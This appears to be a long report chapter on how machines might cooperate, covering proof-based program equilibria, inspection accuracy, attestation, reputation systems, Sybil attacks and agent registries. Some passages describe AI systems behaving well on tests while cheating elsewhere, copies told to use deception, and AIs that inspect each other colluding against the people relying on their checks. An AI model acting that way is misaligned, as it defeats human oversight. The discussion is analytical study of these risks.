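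Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself CliqueBot. They point out that it is brittle, since two CliqueBots that differ by a single space will defect against each other. Machines that all ran the same file could use the rule among themselves, but it would fail as soon as some of them learned something and changed.

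### Proving that the other will cooperate

A better program would check what the other program does, regardless of how it was written. It could do this by running the other program, but if each program runs the other, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and neither finishes.

Barasz and colleagues avoid this with a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers, which can express facts about programs because a program's code can be written as a number. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, no program can cheat FairBot.

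Two FairBots might both cooperate, each having proved that the other will, or both defect, each having found no proof because the other found none. A result in logic called Löb's theorem settles which happens. It says that if a formal system can prove, about some statement, "if this statement has a proof, then it is true," then the system can also prove the statement itself.

Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

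1. FairBot 2 cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so if A has a proof, B is true. In the same way, if B has a proof, A is true.
2. Suppose that "A and B" has a proof. Then A has a proof and so does B.
3. By step 1, A and B are both true.
4. So if "A and B" has a proof, it is true. This follows from the two programs' code, and Peano Arithmetic can prove it.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can therefore prove "A and B".

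Both searches succeed, and both FairBots cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a proof, then A and B are true." Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S has one. Together with S, this gives a proof of "A and B", which by step 4 means that A and B are true. So if S has a proof, A and B are true. This conditional is S itself, so the reasoning above is a proof of S. Since S has a proof, A and B are true.

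FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. A real program would have to limit the length of the proofs it searches for, but the result still holds if the limit is high enough.

The exact rule matters a great deal, and one that sounds more generous than FairBot's can do worse. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. When two of these programs meet, both defect, by the same argument as for FairBot with defection in place of cooperation. When one meets a FairBot with a limit on proof length, it cooperates and the FairBot defects.

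FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although it could defect against that program and lose nothing. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots but defects against unconditional cooperators.

For its second proof, PrudentBot has to show that FairBot defects against a constant defector. To do this, it must rule out FairBot finding a false proof that the defector cooperates. Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot has to add that consistency as an axiom.

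Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot's defection against unconditional cooperators with the example of someone who has a cold. The virus could have mutated into something worse, but nobody thinks the patient should repay it for not doing so by spreading it. That is reasonable for viruses, but PrudentBot, which detects cheats perfectly but has no goodwill, would treat an unconditionally kind person the same way.

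### Simulating the other player

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a way for programs to simulate each other without running forever. The paper's program cooperates with a small probability ε without simulating the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, each may simulate the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates without simulating anything. Each program above it in the chain copies this, so the real players cooperate too. If ε is 0.1, the chain is ten programs long on average.

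Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies the other player. Against his program, an agent that always helps gets b − c, while one that always cheats gets b with probability ε. Helping is better when (1 − ε)b > c, or 1 − ε > c/b, which is the threshold for tit for tat with 1 − ε in place of the chance of meeting again. Two machines that meet only once can therefore get the benefits of a long relationship by simulating repeated meetings.

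But a program must not be able to tell when it is in a simulation. If it could, it would cooperate there and defect in the real game.

Machines would not have to agree on a method in advance. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, showed that his simulating program and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. Larger groups are harder, because the simulating program can't run more than one simulation without the risk of never finishing. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains this problem. In a group of three, each program would have to simulate two others, each of which would usually simulate two more. With ε at 0.1, the simulations would multiply faster than they ended. Hume's thousand neighbours could not drain their meadow this way, though they could if they all submitted the same exact-copy program.

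### How accurate an inspection has to be

All these programs read each other perfectly, but real inspections are sometimes wrong. The following derivation of how accurate they must be is original to this report.

Suppose a partner inspects an agent and helps it only if it passes. The inspection catches a cheat with probability d and wrongly rejects an honest agent with probability f. An honest agent always helps its partner, so it pays c and gets b with probability 1 − f. A cheat pays nothing and gets b with probability 1 − d. Honesty pays when

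(1 − f)b − c > (1 − d)b, which simplifies to d − f > c/b.

With b = 3, c = 1 and f = 0.2, an honest agent gets 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4 on average. Honesty pays if the inspection catches more than about 53% of cheats:

| Chance of catching a cheat (d) | Honest agent gets | Cheat gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

So an inspection can miss four cheats in ten and still make cheating a bad choice. But an inspector can't make up for a poor test by being more suspicious. A test that caught 95% of cheats but also rejected 70% of honest agents would give d − f = 0.25, which is below one third. Honest agents would lose 0.1 on average, and cheats would gain 0.15.

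The threshold is lower if a rejected agent can withdraw its own help. Hume's first farmer, for example, owes nothing if the second never turns up. An honest agent then gets 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the inspection only has to catch about 47% of cheats.

Trusting those who pass must also be worthwhile for the inspector. The second farmer still needs more than a one-in-three chance that the first is honest. Suppose d = 0.6 and f = 0.2. If 50 farmers in 100 are honest, 40 honest farmers and 20 cheats will pass, so the second farmer should trust them. If only 10 are honest, 8 honest farmers and 36 cheats will pass, and the second farmer does better to refuse them all. An inspection that can keep an honest population honest can therefore still fail to start cooperation among cheats.

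The value of d also depends on the cheats, which can redesign themselves to pass the inspection. If a cheat can make itself look exactly like an honest agent, the inspection will reject both equally often. Then d = f, and a player does better by cheating, however little it would give up by helping. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, inspection adds no new stable outcomes in which each player submits a single program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. They give the example of a program that others can test but not read. It can behave well on every test and cheat everywhere else, unless the real situation looks just like a test.

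In simulations, eight programs played the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and programs that scored above average became more common. When each program could read the other's code in full, every population that started from a random mixture ended up cooperating completely. This result assumes that certain proofs are too long for the programs to find, which nobody has established. Assuming instead that the programs can find them, about 96% of populations ended up cooperating completely. FairBot with a limit on proof length was the only program present in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

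Duclaux and colleagues then gave the programs only partial information about each other. More information generally led to more cooperation, with a few exceptions when the programs had very little. But the eight programs were fixed, so a cheating program could not change to become harder to detect.

Cooperation among machines may not be good for people. Some safety methods use one AI to check another's work, and Duclaux and colleagues worry that AIs able to inspect each other could collude against the people relying on those checks.

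### What a machine can show about itself

FairBot is a few lines of code that its designers wrote to be understood. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, consists largely of billions of numbers adjusted by training. Anyone who has the file can read every number, but nobody can yet reliably tell from them what the network will do in an unfamiliar situation or what its goals are.

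This rules out some of these methods but not all. Machines could compare two networks number by number, as CliqueBot would. They would also have to compare the instructions and memories given to each network, since two copies can act differently if one has orders to cheat. A machine could also run a copy of the other's network and watch what it did. Proof is much harder. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It*, know of no theorem about an AI in an unknown environment that people could actually prove and that would mean the AI was safe. They treat the proofs in FairBot as a stand-in for other reasoning, which could be less certain.

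Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but researchers found in 2026 that the written reasoning had become a less reliable guide to what a model will do.

Inspecting a machine's program doesn't help if the machine is secretly running another one. Barasz and colleagues themselves call the perfectly reliable exchange of code artificial. Attestation partly solves this problem. A manufacturer puts a secret key inside a chip. When the machine loads a program, the chip computes a fingerprint of it, a number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the program. A partner sends the chip a new random number, and the chip uses its key to sign that number together with the fingerprint. The partner then checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it inspected. The new random number prevents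 the machine from resending an old answer.

Attestation shows that a genuine chip loaded the stated program, provided that the manufacturer is honest and nobody has stolen the key or tampered with the chip. It doesn't show that the program is honest. For a neural network, it establishes which billions of numbers the machine loaded, but the partner still has to work out how the network will behave. The agent could also attest an honest program on one computer and cheat using another.

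Proofs of computation rely on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. A machine runs a program on some input and produces a short proof that it ran the program correctly. Others can check this proof with far less work than running the program. Some versions keep the program secret, so a company could prove that its network gave a particular answer without revealing the network. But producing the proof takes much more computing than running the program. The proof also covers only that one run, so it is no evidence of what the program would do with a different input.

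Both methods describe a program at a particular time, and a machine that learns may later run a different one. Its partners could demand a new attestation after every change and stop cooperating if the new version failed inspection. This threat would deter cheating only while the machine still needed their cooperation.

### Language models that read each other's strategies

Early attempts to have ordinary programs inspect each other went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three programs in a 2013 tournament with visible code ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models are much better at reading programs, and researchers have begun to test whether this helps.

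Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it must have been following the logic. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance.

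If the model were wrong equally often about strategies that cooperated and strategies that didn't, an accuracy of 88% would give d − f = 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76, far above one third. But the strategies came from a public library, and the people who wrote them had no reason to mislead a reader, so accuracy may be lower for strategies written to deceive.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. They told some copies to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Each copy could rewrite its program nine times, each time after seeing its opponent's last version. The deceptive copies took some advantage of the cooperative ones but did not score much better than their opponents overall. The programs examined each other's code most in the first round. After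 that, the models mostly adapted to what their opponents had done, and in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple variants of tit for tat.

The researchers then used the scores to simulate competition between the three types. Visible code made it harder for deceptive agents to win, but cooperative agents did not reliably win either. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of either cooperative or deceptive agents could be stable. In a more complicated game, where players moved around a grid collecting coins, the plain score-maximisers displaced both other types.

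Glass used strategies written in plain English instead of code. In his game, one player reads the other's strategy, then either splits 60 units equally or keeps them all. He assumes that each extra unit is worth less than the last. Sharing then lowers the first player's payoff by 0.68 and raises the other's by 3.43, so this is a donation game in which b is about five times c. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both strategies in each pairing and decided what the first player's strategy required.

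Nine strategies played, and these were some of the scores:

| Strategy | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with anyone who would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those who also share with cheats | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Never share | 40.4 |

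Selfish came last because every other strategy except Generous refused to share with it. The coalition punishes Generous for sharing with cheats, while Chivalry punishes anyone who takes advantage of Generous. Glass simulated competition among the nine strategies from 2,000 random starting mixtures. Under strong selection, about 80% of the runs ended with the coalition among the winners and Generous almost extinct. In the other 20%, Chivalry and Generous both survived. Machines that could read each other's strategies might therefore come to protect the unconditionally kind or drive them out, depending on the initial mix of strategies.

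Two other language models reached the same decision as Claude Opus 4.6 in 79 and 78 of the 81 pairings. Being misunderstood still matters, because an agent loses about five times as much when another wrongly refuses to share with it as it would lose by sharing once, so agents would have good reason to make their strategies easy to read.

As with two FairBots, sharing and not sharing are both consistent with the rule that two Mirrors follow. The model judging the game chose sharing, but no theorem guaranteed this, and Glass attributes it to the judge rather than the strategies. The judge also applied every strategy faithfully, so no player could publish one strategy and follow another, the kind of cheating attestation is meant to prevent.

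### Deals that humans might be unable to join

Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligences could make deals by reading each other's minds, much as FairBot reads code. A partner that wants FairBot's help can get it only by cooperating. A superintelligence could likewise refuse to deal with others that would break their word, which would give those others a reason to keep it.

Humans can't do this, in their view, because people can't tell whether an AI will still keep its word after becoming far more capable. People would also have to be willing to refuse to release an AI. If they were desperate enough to release any AI, a superintelligence looking back would see that its promise had made no difference. They would be like the unconditional cooperator that PrudentBot exploits.

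This argument is strong for today's neural networks. Nobody has observed whether an AI keeps its promises after becoming a superintelligence, so nobody could know d or f for a test that claimed to predict this.

The claim about superintelligences is less certain. FairBot's code is simple, but a superintelligence might be too complicated even for another superintelligence to understand, especially if it was trying to hide something. Superintelligences that wanted to be trusted could leave the deal to something simpler, such as an agent they built together, as in the mergers described earlier.

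Humans might be able to use a limited form of this inspection. An AI could put money under the control of a short program that paid out when certain conditions were met, and people could read that program even if they could not read the AI. But the program could enforce only the part of the deal it controlled, such as the payment. It could not make a superintelligence treat people well after they had lost the power to stop it.

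## Reputation among agents that can be copied and renamed

A machine that can't read another's code, or can't understand it, can still find out how the other has treated past partners. This lets agents cooperate even if the same two never meet again. Hume's second farmer might help a stranger with his harvest because the neighbours would hear about it, and one of them would help the farmer with his own.

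Nowak and Sigmund (1998) modeled this idea in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*. In each round, two randomly chosen players meet, and one of them, the donor, decides whether to help the other. Helping raises the donor's score by one, and refusing lowers it by one. Each player has a threshold and helps only those whose score reaches it. Players who earn more leave more offspring with the same threshold. In one simulation, each of the 100 players had an average of 2.5 meetings per generation, so the same two hardly ever met again. After 166 generations, every player had a threshold of zero, which meant helping newcomers and anyone who had helped at least as often as they had refused.

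Players can't act on records they haven't seen. Suppose a donor knows the other player's record with probability q, and refuses only known cheats. The record then works like an inspection that catches a cheat with probability q and never rejects an honest agent, so honesty pays when

q > c/b.

Suppose receiving help adds 3 to an agent's payoff (b = 3) and giving help subtracts 1 (c = 1). An honest agent that gives and receives help once gets 2. A cheat that gives nothing gets an average of 1.5 if half the donors know its record and refuse to help, but 2.25 if only a quarter do. Cheating therefore does better when fewer than a third of donors know the record. This threshold depends on the model, though. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* lets both reputation and help vary by degree, and finds that gaps in agents' knowledge mainly affect how the population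 settles down.

### Justified and unjustified refusals

Cooperation did not last when Nowak and Sigmund allowed occasional mutations. Players who helped everyone gradually spread among those who refused to help cheats. This let cheats return until stricter players drove them out again.

Part of the problem is that the scoring rule penalises every refusal, including a refusal to help a known cheat. Suppose one refusal is enough to spoil an honest agent's record. Refusing to help a cheat saves the agent 1 now but loses it 3q the next time it needs help, so if q is above one third, it does better to help. Records known well enough to make honesty worthwhile therefore also discourage agents from punishing anyone. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* cites later models in which this kind of scoring failed to keep cooperation stable once players made mistakes.

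A better rule takes account of whom the donor refused. Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically for rules that could sustain cooperation despite errors and found eight, now known as the leading eight. Under all of them, anyone who refuses an agent in good standing gets a bad reputation, but an agent in good standing can refuse a cheat without losing its reputation. The rules differ on whether helping a cheat counts as misconduct, as did the coalition and Chivalry strategies in Glass's game.

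When everyone has the same information, populations that follow these rules cooperate fully, and other rules can't displace them (Murase and Hilbe, 2023, *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*). *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) identifies all the stable rules for populations that share their assessments, even if those assessments are sometimes wrong.

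Private judgements cause more trouble because one mistake can lead to several disagreements. Suppose agent A refuses to help B. C knows that B is a cheat and considers the refusal justified, but D has been wrongly told that B is honest and now regards A as a cheat. When D refuses to help A, C concludes that D is a cheat. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that such disagreements can multiply and make the leading eight less effective. A cruder rule that ignored B's reputation would stop the disagreements from spreading, but it would also penalise A for refusing a cheat.

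Machines could avoid some of these disagreements by keeping a single shared record. They would still have to decide whose record it was.

### Whose record is it?

A reputation helps others predict what an agent will do and gives the agent a reason to behave well. In humans, the same individual normally has the character, makes the choice and suffers if others stop dealing with them, but with machines, different agents can fill these roles.

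Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of a network and one of them cheats. This is evidence about all the copies, since they have the same weights, although the one that cheated may have had different instructions. But the threat of a bad reputation for all thousand will deter a copy only if it cares what happens to the others. The copies that wanted titanium cubes would care, but a copy that wanted only its own happiness would not. If the company planned to delete that copy the same evening, a bad reputation couldn't hurt it in later rounds either.

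Retraining can change an agent's behaviour without changing its name, which makes its old record a poorer guide to what it will do. Renaming an agent leaves its behaviour unchanged but can hide its old record. If the paperclip AI had always kept its agreements and the staple AI had broken many, an agent formed by merging them could present itself under either record. Others might reasonably be wary of it, but if mergers let cheats take over good names, cheats would have another reason to merge.

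*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends tying an agent's identity to its operator, software version, payment account, permitted tasks and past behaviour. A partner could then see which of these had changed, though it would still have to decide how far to trust the old record after an update. To deter cheating, the record should be attached to whoever chooses the agent's behaviour and benefits from it. That is usually a company or a person now, but among artificial successors it might be a large group of copies with the same goals.

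### The price of a new name

An agent that can change its name can cheat and then start again without a bad record. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who joined an online support group with a false story about an eating disorder. After the members discovered the lie, she joined other groups with new stories. A similar hoax led a group for parents of premature babies to start checking that members were telling the truth, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

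Suppose everyone trusts newcomers, and b = 3 and c = 1. An agent that keeps its name and helps gets 2 each round. An agent that cheats gets 3, then has to buy a new name for a price F, leaving 3 − F. Cheating stops being worthwhile when F is above 1. In general, a new name has to cost more than c, the amount a cheat saves by not helping, to deter cheating. The size of b doesn't matter, because trusted newcomers receive the same help as everyone else.

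The price F must be higher if the agent might leave before it needs another name. If the chance of another round is 90%, a cheat pays for a new name only nine times in ten, so F has to be above 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

If agents can change names freely, others can discourage renaming by treating newcomers badly. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. For example, when strangers traded cards for the game Magic online, the one without a reputation had to send a card first and hope to get one back. With the numbers above, a newcomer who helps and gets nothing in return loses the 3 it would have received. If established agents refused newcomers in four meetings out of ten, newcomers would lose an average of 1.2 per meeting, which is enough to deter renaming. But each refusal saves the established agent only 1, so the pair's combined loss is 2.

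Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players can change names freely and occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement can do much better than imposing dues on newcomers. In their donation game, with b = 2 and c = 1, the dues use up about 5% of what full cooperation would provide if players stay for an average of ten rounds, and about 14% if they stay for only four. A successor that constantly started short-lived copies would therefore lose a lot by distrusting newcomers, unless new copies could inherit a record.

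An entry fee seems less wasteful, because somebody receives the money, but a fee high enough to deter rich agents from cheating and renaming can keep poor agents out. Suppose a rich agent cares about each unit of money a hundredth as much as a poor one does. The fee would have to be above 111 to deter the rich agent. A poor agent that expected to stay for ten rounds would gain only 20 from cooperating, so it would never join.

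Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each player one permanent name that nobody can trace to their real identity. They illustrate the procedure with carbon paper. A player writes a new name on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside. An intermediary checks that this player hasn't made a request before, then signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet, which the player can then show to others. Cryptography can do the same with digital messages.

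The intermediary never sees the new name, but it must recognise the player who is asking. This is easier with people, because they are hard to duplicate and governments already keep records of them. But a machine could copy itself and send each copy to ask for a name.

### One party posing as many

The computer scientist John Douceur named this problem the Sybil attack. If five agents vote on whether a sixth is honest and one party secretly controls three of them, that party decides the result.

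Douceur asked in *The Sybil Attack* how agents could prove they were separate without an authority to vouch for them. The only direct proof is to do something that a single agent could not. A tester might send each agent a different puzzle that takes an hour of computing and demand all the answers within the hour. But an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest agent could still pass as 50 agents. If the tester didn't test everyone at once, the attacker could reuse its computers for each test and pass as any number of agents.

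Letting agents vouch for one another doesn't solve the problem. Suppose they accept anyone who has the support of ten agents they already accept. An attacker that got ten false identities accepted could use those to vouch for any number of others. If 1,000 honest agents ran their tests at different times, even an attacker with very little computing power could present one identity to the first ten, another to the next ten, and so on until it had 100 accepted identities.

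Douceur concluded that large systems can't prevent Sybil attacks without some central authority, except under conditions they could never meet in practice. For instance, the participants would need almost equal resources and would all have to run their tests at the same time. He pointed out that many systems rely on an authority implicitly, such as the organisation that allocates internet addresses or the maker of a chip with a built-in key. Attestation relies on the chip's maker in the same way.

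Copies make this harder still. Fifty copies of a machine running on fifty computers are separate and would pass any test of that, but if they share a goal, their fifty opinions may be no more informative than one. A reputation system depends on knowing whether its reviewers are independent, and a test of computing power can't show that.

### Weighing other agents' opinions

Another approach is to give more weight to reviewers who have good reputations themselves. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed such a system in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* for file-sharing networks, where some users (called peers) were offering fake or damaged files. Each peer scores every other by subtracting the number of bad downloads from the number of good ones, and treats negative scores as zero. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to one, so nobody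 can gain influence by handing out enormous scores.

Suppose A, B and C have these opinions of one another:

| | Opinion of A | Opinion of B | Opinion of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | Score 6, share 0.75 | Score 2, share 0.25 |
| B | Score 5, share 1 | – | Score −2, share 0 |
| C | Score 4, share 0.5 | Score 4, share 0.5 | – |

The designers have to choose some peers to trust from the start, and here they choose A. In each round of the calculation, A automatically receives 20% of all the trust. Each peer's opinions then direct the other 80%, in proportion to the trust that peer had in the previous round:

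- A's trust = 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 × B's trust + 0.5 × C's trust)
- B's trust = 0.8 × (0.75 × A's trust + 0.5 × C's trust)
- C's trust = 0.8 × 0.25 × A's trust

If all three begin with equal trust, the figures change like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After one round | 0.600 | 0.333 | 0.067 |
| After two rounds | 0.493 | 0.387 | 0.120 |
| Final values | 0.532 | 0.362 | 0.106 |

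C ends up with little trust because it sent B bad files and because A, whose opinion counts most, prefers B. A new peer has no trust until another peer rates it well, so a cheat gains nothing by changing its name.

The automatic 20% counters peers that praise one another. Suppose B and C do this, and A has never had a good file from either. In EigenTrust, a peer with nobody to trust relies on the peers chosen at the start. A is the only one here, so it relies on itself. Without the automatic 20%, B and C would keep the two thirds of the trust they began with. With it, they lose a fifth of their remaining trust in every round and end up with nothing.

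But now suppose C sends A one good file. C is the only other peer A has reason to trust, so all of A's trust goes to C. The final values become 0.2 for A, 0.356 for B and 0.444 for C. One good file has raised the combined share of B and C from zero to 80%. The gain would be much smaller in a large network, where A would have other good partners. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge the underlying weakness, which is that shares can show that one peer is better than another but not that either is good.

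EigenTrust also assumes that peers who supply good files give honest opinions of other peers. A cheat could supply good files for months and then recommend its accomplices. In simulations, the system still greatly reduced bad downloads when up to 70% of the peers colluded against it. But the peers that the designers trust at the start must be honest, so the system depends on a small authority of the kind Douceur thought necessary.

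### What a good record was worth on eBay

The auction site eBay let buyers and sellers rate each other after each sale. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured what a good record was worth by working with an established seller of vintage postcards, who sold matched batches of cards under his usual name and a new one. Buyers were willing to pay more when he used his established name, by 8.1% of the selling price.

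That may not be enough to keep a seller honest. Suppose he takes $50 for postcards he never sends, then has to trade under a new name. He then gets about $4 less for each sale of the same size, so it takes 13 sales for his losses to exceed the $50 he gained. It would take longer if buyers gradually came to trust the new name.

The working paper *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2003) describes a second experiment, in which one or two negative ratings did not affect the prices received by new sellers with few positive ratings. Buyers may already have distrusted new sellers so much that a negative rating made little difference.

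Users could also escape their ratings by registering again with a different email address. Many seemed reluctant to leave bad ratings for fear of retaliation, and eBay's founder had to urge them to do so when it was deserved. Friedman and Resnick mention a seller who, after a purchase went wrong, sent the buyer a cheque for more than he had paid and asked him not to leave a negative comment.

### Identities for AI agents

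AI agents can already make purchases and send emails, so the people they deal with need to know who is responsible for them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed giving agents identifiers that would link an action to the agent, its user and the companies behind it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an ID for each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. This would help an investigator trace an incident, but a chat session may be over before anyone has reason to punish it. To deter misconduct, the ID would have to lead to someone who could still be punished. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that criminals could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users.

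Other proposals deal with permission. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes how a website could check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent represents a particular person, and that this person has allowed what the agent is trying to do. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, cryptography can ensure that it doesn't pass on more authority than it has, according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026). For example, an agent with permission to spend $200 on a flight could let a second agent spend $150, but not $300.

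Companies have begun to build such checks into payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol in which the user's signed authorisation applies only to a particular transaction, and a Visa protocol that lets shops verify an agent's identity. These checks can show that an agent had permission to buy a ticket, but not whether it usually buys the right one. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published in November 2025, it was too early to tell whether identity systems for agents would work on a large scale.

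### A public registry for agents

ERC-8004 goes further and is meant to give agents public reputations. It is a standard for blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together, and it launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. It has one registry for agents' identities, another for ratings, and a third intended for independent checks of agents' work.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied everything the first two registries recorded on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no working version of the third registry.

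| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers who showed signs of a Sybil attack | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
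| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

To look for Sybil attacks, Xiong and colleagues traced the first money in each reviewer's account to its original source and grouped the accounts that shared one. A shared source doesn't prove that one party controlled the accounts, because unrelated people can receive money from the same place. But the largest groups also gave the same few scores to long lists of agents, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

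The registry's only rule against self-rating is that an agent's owner or operator can't rate it from their own account, so they can open another account and rate it from there. The registry also accepts almost any number as a rating. Some users entered scores out of 5, others scores out of 100, and others an agent's revenue in dollars. Because the registry calculates a plain average, a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced one agent's average from 99.9 to zero, even though it had 1,552 ratings.

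Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting ratings to a fixed range and using the median, which no single extreme rating can move very far. But an attacker could outvote those 1,552 ratings with 1,553 false ones, which would cost about $4 at the median price on Base. They therefore also recommend requiring evidence of a real transaction, making influence more expensive when more money is at stake, and limiting each party's influence however many accounts it has. Limiting a party's influence requires identifying which accounts belong to it, which is the problem Douceur described.

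The standard's designers warned about Sybil attacks and didn't present the plain average as trustworthy. They expected others to build better scoring systems on top of the registries. These results show that a record can be permanent and public without being reliable. They come from the first few months, so they don't rule out that a public registry could work.

A cheat could also buy an honest agent's reputation, because the ratings are attached to the agent's identity, which is a token that its owner can transfer.

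### Deciding what counts as misconduct

These systems can serve some of the purposes that memory and gossip serve among people. A ledger preserves past transactions, a signature shows who authorised a payment, and EigenTrust can combine far more opinions than a person could. These records could influence agents that feel no shame, as long as the agents expected future partners to check them. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that machines could get the benefits of honour by other means.

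But somebody still has to decide what deserves a bad rating. Friedman and Resnick give the example of a backgammon player who is losing when the internet connection fails. The opponent can't tell this from quitting out of bad sportsmanship. A registry could penalise every interrupted game, much as soybeans penalise bacteria that can't supply nitrogen. That would be simple and discourage quitting, but it would also punish honest players with poor connections.

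Justified refusals are harder to judge. Suppose an agent declines to deliver goods because it has good evidence that the buyer is a cheat. The ledger shows only that the goods never arrived. Other agents would have to know the buyer's reputation at the time, and agree on it, to apply any of the leading eight rules. ERC-8004 lets each user decide which reviewers to believe. Everyone sees the same entries but still judges them privately, so disagreements could spread just as they did among A, B, C and D.

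A central authority could settle such cases, but everyone would have to trust it. Agents could also agree beforehand on what counts as a breach and who decides, as people do when they name an arbitrator in a contract. They would still need a way to judge the arbitrator, whose mistakes are harder to recognise than a missing delivery.

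## Sharing information among machines that may err or lie

Almost any machine that can't observe everything for itself has to rely on what others tell it, as an arbitrator relies on the parties' accounts of what happened. Its informants may be wrong, or they may gain by misleading it. Agents with the same goal have no reason to lie to each other, but they still have to decide what is worth saying.

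### What to tell a partner with the same goal

In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied when the members of a team should share information. They define a team as a group whose members share one goal but know different things. Sending and reading messages takes time and attention, so a message is worth sending only if it improves the team's decisions enough to justify the effort.

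Suppose a scout machine has found ore somewhere along a track one kilometre long and has to tell a drilling machine where. Before the scout reports, every point is equally likely. The team's loss grows with the square of the driller's distance from the ore, so missing by 100 metres loses 1 unit and missing by 200 metres loses 4. With no message, the driller does best to drill in the middle. One bit (a single yes or no) can tell it which half of the track holds the ore, and each further bit can halve the remaining stretch.

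| Bits sent | Average loss | Saved by the last bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.33 | – |
| 1 | 2.08 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.39 |

If sending each bit loses the team 1 unit, the scout should send only two bits, even though it knows exactly where the ore is. If a faster connection cut that loss to 0.1 units, the scout should send three.

Team members can also agree that silence means there is nothing unusual to report. A machine that has something unusual to report on five days in 100 could then send messages only on those days. But if a warning were lost, the others would assume that nothing was wrong, so the team might still want a routine message now and then.

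Even the copies that all wanted titanium cubes would need rules about who tells whom what.

### What to believe from a partner with a different goal

Now suppose the scout wants the drill to go in 50 metres east of the ore, perhaps because it gets to keep another mineral there. The driller knows the scout's preference but can't check its reports, and talking uses none of the scout's resources. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a speaker can convey in such a situation.

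If the driller believed exact figures, the scout would add 50 metres to the true one. If the driller then subtracted 50, the scout would add 100, and so on. The driller therefore can't rely on any exact figure. Vaguer reports can still be honest, because a scout that can only choose between large regions can't exaggerate slightly.

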